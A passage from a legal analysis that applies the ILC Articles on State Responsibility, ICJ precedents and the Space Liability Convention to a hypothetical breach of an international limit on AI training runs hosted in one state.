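Article 42 defines which states count as injured. When a state owes a duty to a group, such as the parties to a treaty, another member is injured if the breach specially affects it. State N plainly meets this condition after the blackout. All the other parties are also injured if the breach radically changes their position with respect to further performance of the duty. The ILC had disarmament treaties in mind, because each party gives up its weapons only on the understanding that the others will too.

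A limit on AI training depends on a similar understanding. If State H deliberately hosted F's run so that State D could get ahead of its rivals, every party would have a good argument that it was injured. That argument would be weaker if the breach were an oversight by one inspector, because the other parties could reasonably be expected to keep observing the limit.

Under Article 48, a party can complain without being injured if the duty protects a collective interest of the group. The Court accepted in 2012 that Belgium could sue Senegal for failing to bring Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, to trial, and in 2022 that the Gambia could sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. Neither had to show that the breach had specially affected it. A state that sues on this basis may demand that the breach end and claim reparation on behalf of the injured state or other victims.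 Oyarzábal notes that it is unsettled whether this reparation includes compensation. The answer would matter if State N depended too heavily on trade with State H to bring the claim itself.

A state outside the agreement could not claim under it, even if the model had damaged that state's power grid. It would have to rely on customary law.

### Several responsible states

Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may claim against each of them, but may not recover more in total than it lost. A state that pays can ask the others to contribute. However, if State D ordered the run, its wrongful act would usually be separate from State H's failure to prevent the run.

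Separate acts can still contribute to a single injury. The International Court of Justice said in the Congo case that one contributor may sometimes have to make full reparation, while in other cases a court should divide responsibility among the contributors. It gave no formula, but it rejected the Congo's attempt to hold Uganda responsible for 45% of all the war damage, a share based on how much of the country had been under Ugandan influence.

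Dividing compensation among host states by formula is difficult. For the run that F splits equally among three hosts, a division by FLOP would make each pay a third. But F needed every part to complete the model, so State N could argue that any one of the three should pay the whole amount. A court might treat the hosts differently if one had received a warning and the others knew nothing. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by making all the hosts in breach jointly liable and letting them settle the shares among themselves.

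### Getting the case before a court

State N may have a strong claim but no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, either in advance or for that case. The Congo also tried to sue Rwanda, whose army had fought Uganda's in the Congolese city of Kisangani, but the Court ruled it had no jurisdiction.

Fewer than half of the UN's members have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. Malaysia, Singapore, China and the United States have not. Malaysia and Singapore took their dispute over the island of Pedra Branca to the Court only after signing a special agreement to do so. An AI agreement would therefore need its own clause giving a court or tribunal jurisdiction over disputes about training.

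State D's absence could also block part of the case. In 1954 the Court declined to decide who should receive gold taken from Rome, because it would have had to rule first on Albania's responsibility, and Albania had not consented. If State N accused State H of assisting State D, a judge would likewise have to decide first whether State D had acted wrongfully. A claim about State H's own failure to supervise P avoids this problem. In 1992 the Court allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island with Britain and New Zealand.

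A final judgment would come far too late to stop a 36-day run. The Congo sued Uganda in 1999, and the Court did not set its compensation until 2022. The Court can order temporary measures much faster, and those orders are binding. In March 1999 it took one day to order the United States to do all it could to delay the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Arizona executed him on the day of the order. If State H had accepted jurisdiction, State N could ask for a similar order to suspend F's run, but State H's officials would still have to carry it out.

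### Countermeasures

If State H will not go to court, State N may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful. It might suspend the landing rights that an aviation treaty gives State H's airlines. Under Articles 49 to 53, the aim must be to make State H comply, and the measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. State N must normally first call on State H to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It may not use or threaten force, so it could not bomb P's data center as a countermeasure.

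Countermeasures require an existing breach, so the timing rule in Article 14(3) delays State N's response. In late March, State N may be certain that F will exceed the limit, but State H is not yet in breach of the effort clause. State N must wait until around 5 April, when the prohibited model is already coming into existence. A duty to report large bookings could let State N act earlier. If State H had ignored that duty since 1 March, State N could take countermeasures at once to obtain the missing report, but they would have to be proportionate to the reporting breach.

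Hacking P's machines to halt the run after 5 April would be riskier. A pause is reversible, but deleting F's files may not be. The operation might also infringe the rights of State D, which may have done nothing wrong. State H's breach does not excuse State N for wronging another country.

A state can take unfriendly steps that break no obligation without meeting these requirements. State N can refuse to sell chips to State H or cancel a minister's visit whenever it likes, unless it has promised otherwise. For a country that makes advanced chips or the machines used to produce them, this is probably stronger pressure than anything in the Articles. Article 54 leaves open whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures.

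### Force majeure and necessity

State H might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. An armed group's seizure of P's data center could qualify if the group kept the police out, but a shortage of inspectors could not, because it makes supervision difficult but not impossible. An arbitral tribunal applied this distinction in 1990 to France's removal of two agents from the Pacific island where it had agreed to keep them after they sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*.

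If F deceived even diligent inspectors, State H would need to plead force majeure only under the result clause. That defence is not available to a state that has assumed the risk, and the clause's second sentence makes State H responsible even if it has taken every reasonable measure. A claim that F's fraud made prevention impossible would therefore probably fail.

Necessity excuses a breach only if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed. State H might argue that its economy would collapse if it shut down a large data center. That argument would almost certainly fail, because H could suspend one customer's run and P could still rent the chips to others. When Argentina pleaded necessity over its economic crisis of 2001–2002, most investment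 tribunals rejected the defence, as Oyarzábal recounts.

The defence would be stronger for a run that could produce an urgently needed treatment during a deadly epidemic. Even then, State H would have to explain why a smaller model would not be enough, and why it had not asked the other parties for an exemption. If the defence succeeded, State H might still owe compensation for material losses. Article 27 leaves that question open, and Oyarzábal supports Chile's proposal that the ILC address it in its current project.

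### Liability without fault

Negotiators could avoid many of these disputes by making the host state pay for harm whether or not it did anything wrong. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a "launching state" absolutely liable for damage that a space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The term includes any state from whose territory an object is launched, so a country that hosts a foreign company's launch is liable even if its own officials made no mistake. If several states count as launching states, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

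In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for finding and removing the radioactive debris, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless.

A similar clause on AI could make State H liable for harm from any prohibited model trained on its territory. State N would then have to prove that F's model contributed to the blackout, but would no longer have to prove that diligent officials would have stopped the run. It would not matter whether F could have moved elsewhere. The clause would have to specify whether State H could still argue that a lawful model would have done the same damage, or the parties would dispute that point again.

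Liability without fault removes the need to prove negligence, but a claimant would still have to trace the harm to a particular model. That would be more difficult than in the satellite case. Debris stays where it lands, and experts can usually identify its origin, while a criminal group can alter a stolen model, combine it with other software and delete it after the attack.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, draws principles that could apply to AI from compensation for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents and other cross-border risks. These include strict liability, funds that pool the cost of compensation, and "channelling", which directs claims to one designated party so victims don't have to work out who in a long chain was at fault. Tran deliberately does not design an institution, and doubts that rival powers in an AI arms race would readily agree to one. The paper covers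 compensation for injured third parties in general, so it does not settle how much a host state should pay.

The main objection to making host states liable is that they might stop hosting. At the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, P's cluster earns about $950 million a year, but State H receives only the taxes and perhaps some jobs. A single blackout could cost it more than it would ever earn from the data center. Small countries might turn such projects away, and the chips would then go to rich states or to states that refused to join the agreement, where the other parties would have less influence over the chips.

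Spaceflight suggests that this effect need not be large. New Zealand hosts launches by the American company Rocket Lab even though the Convention makes the country liable for damage they cause on the ground. New Zealand law allows the government to require insurance and an indemnity from the company, and State H could demand the same from P and F. Some deterrence would also be useful, since a country that cannot supervise a large cluster should hesitate before accepting one.

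Insurance works less well for very large losses. Tran notes that in the nuclear industry governments sometimes have to cover what private insurers will not, and asks what would justify spending public money this way on private technology that does not clearly produce a public good. An agreement could make P and F pay first, cap State H's share, and cover the rest from an international fund. A levy of 1% on the rent from a cluster like P's would raise about $9.5 million a year, so a levy on a hundred such clusters would take more than two years to cover one $2 billion blackout.
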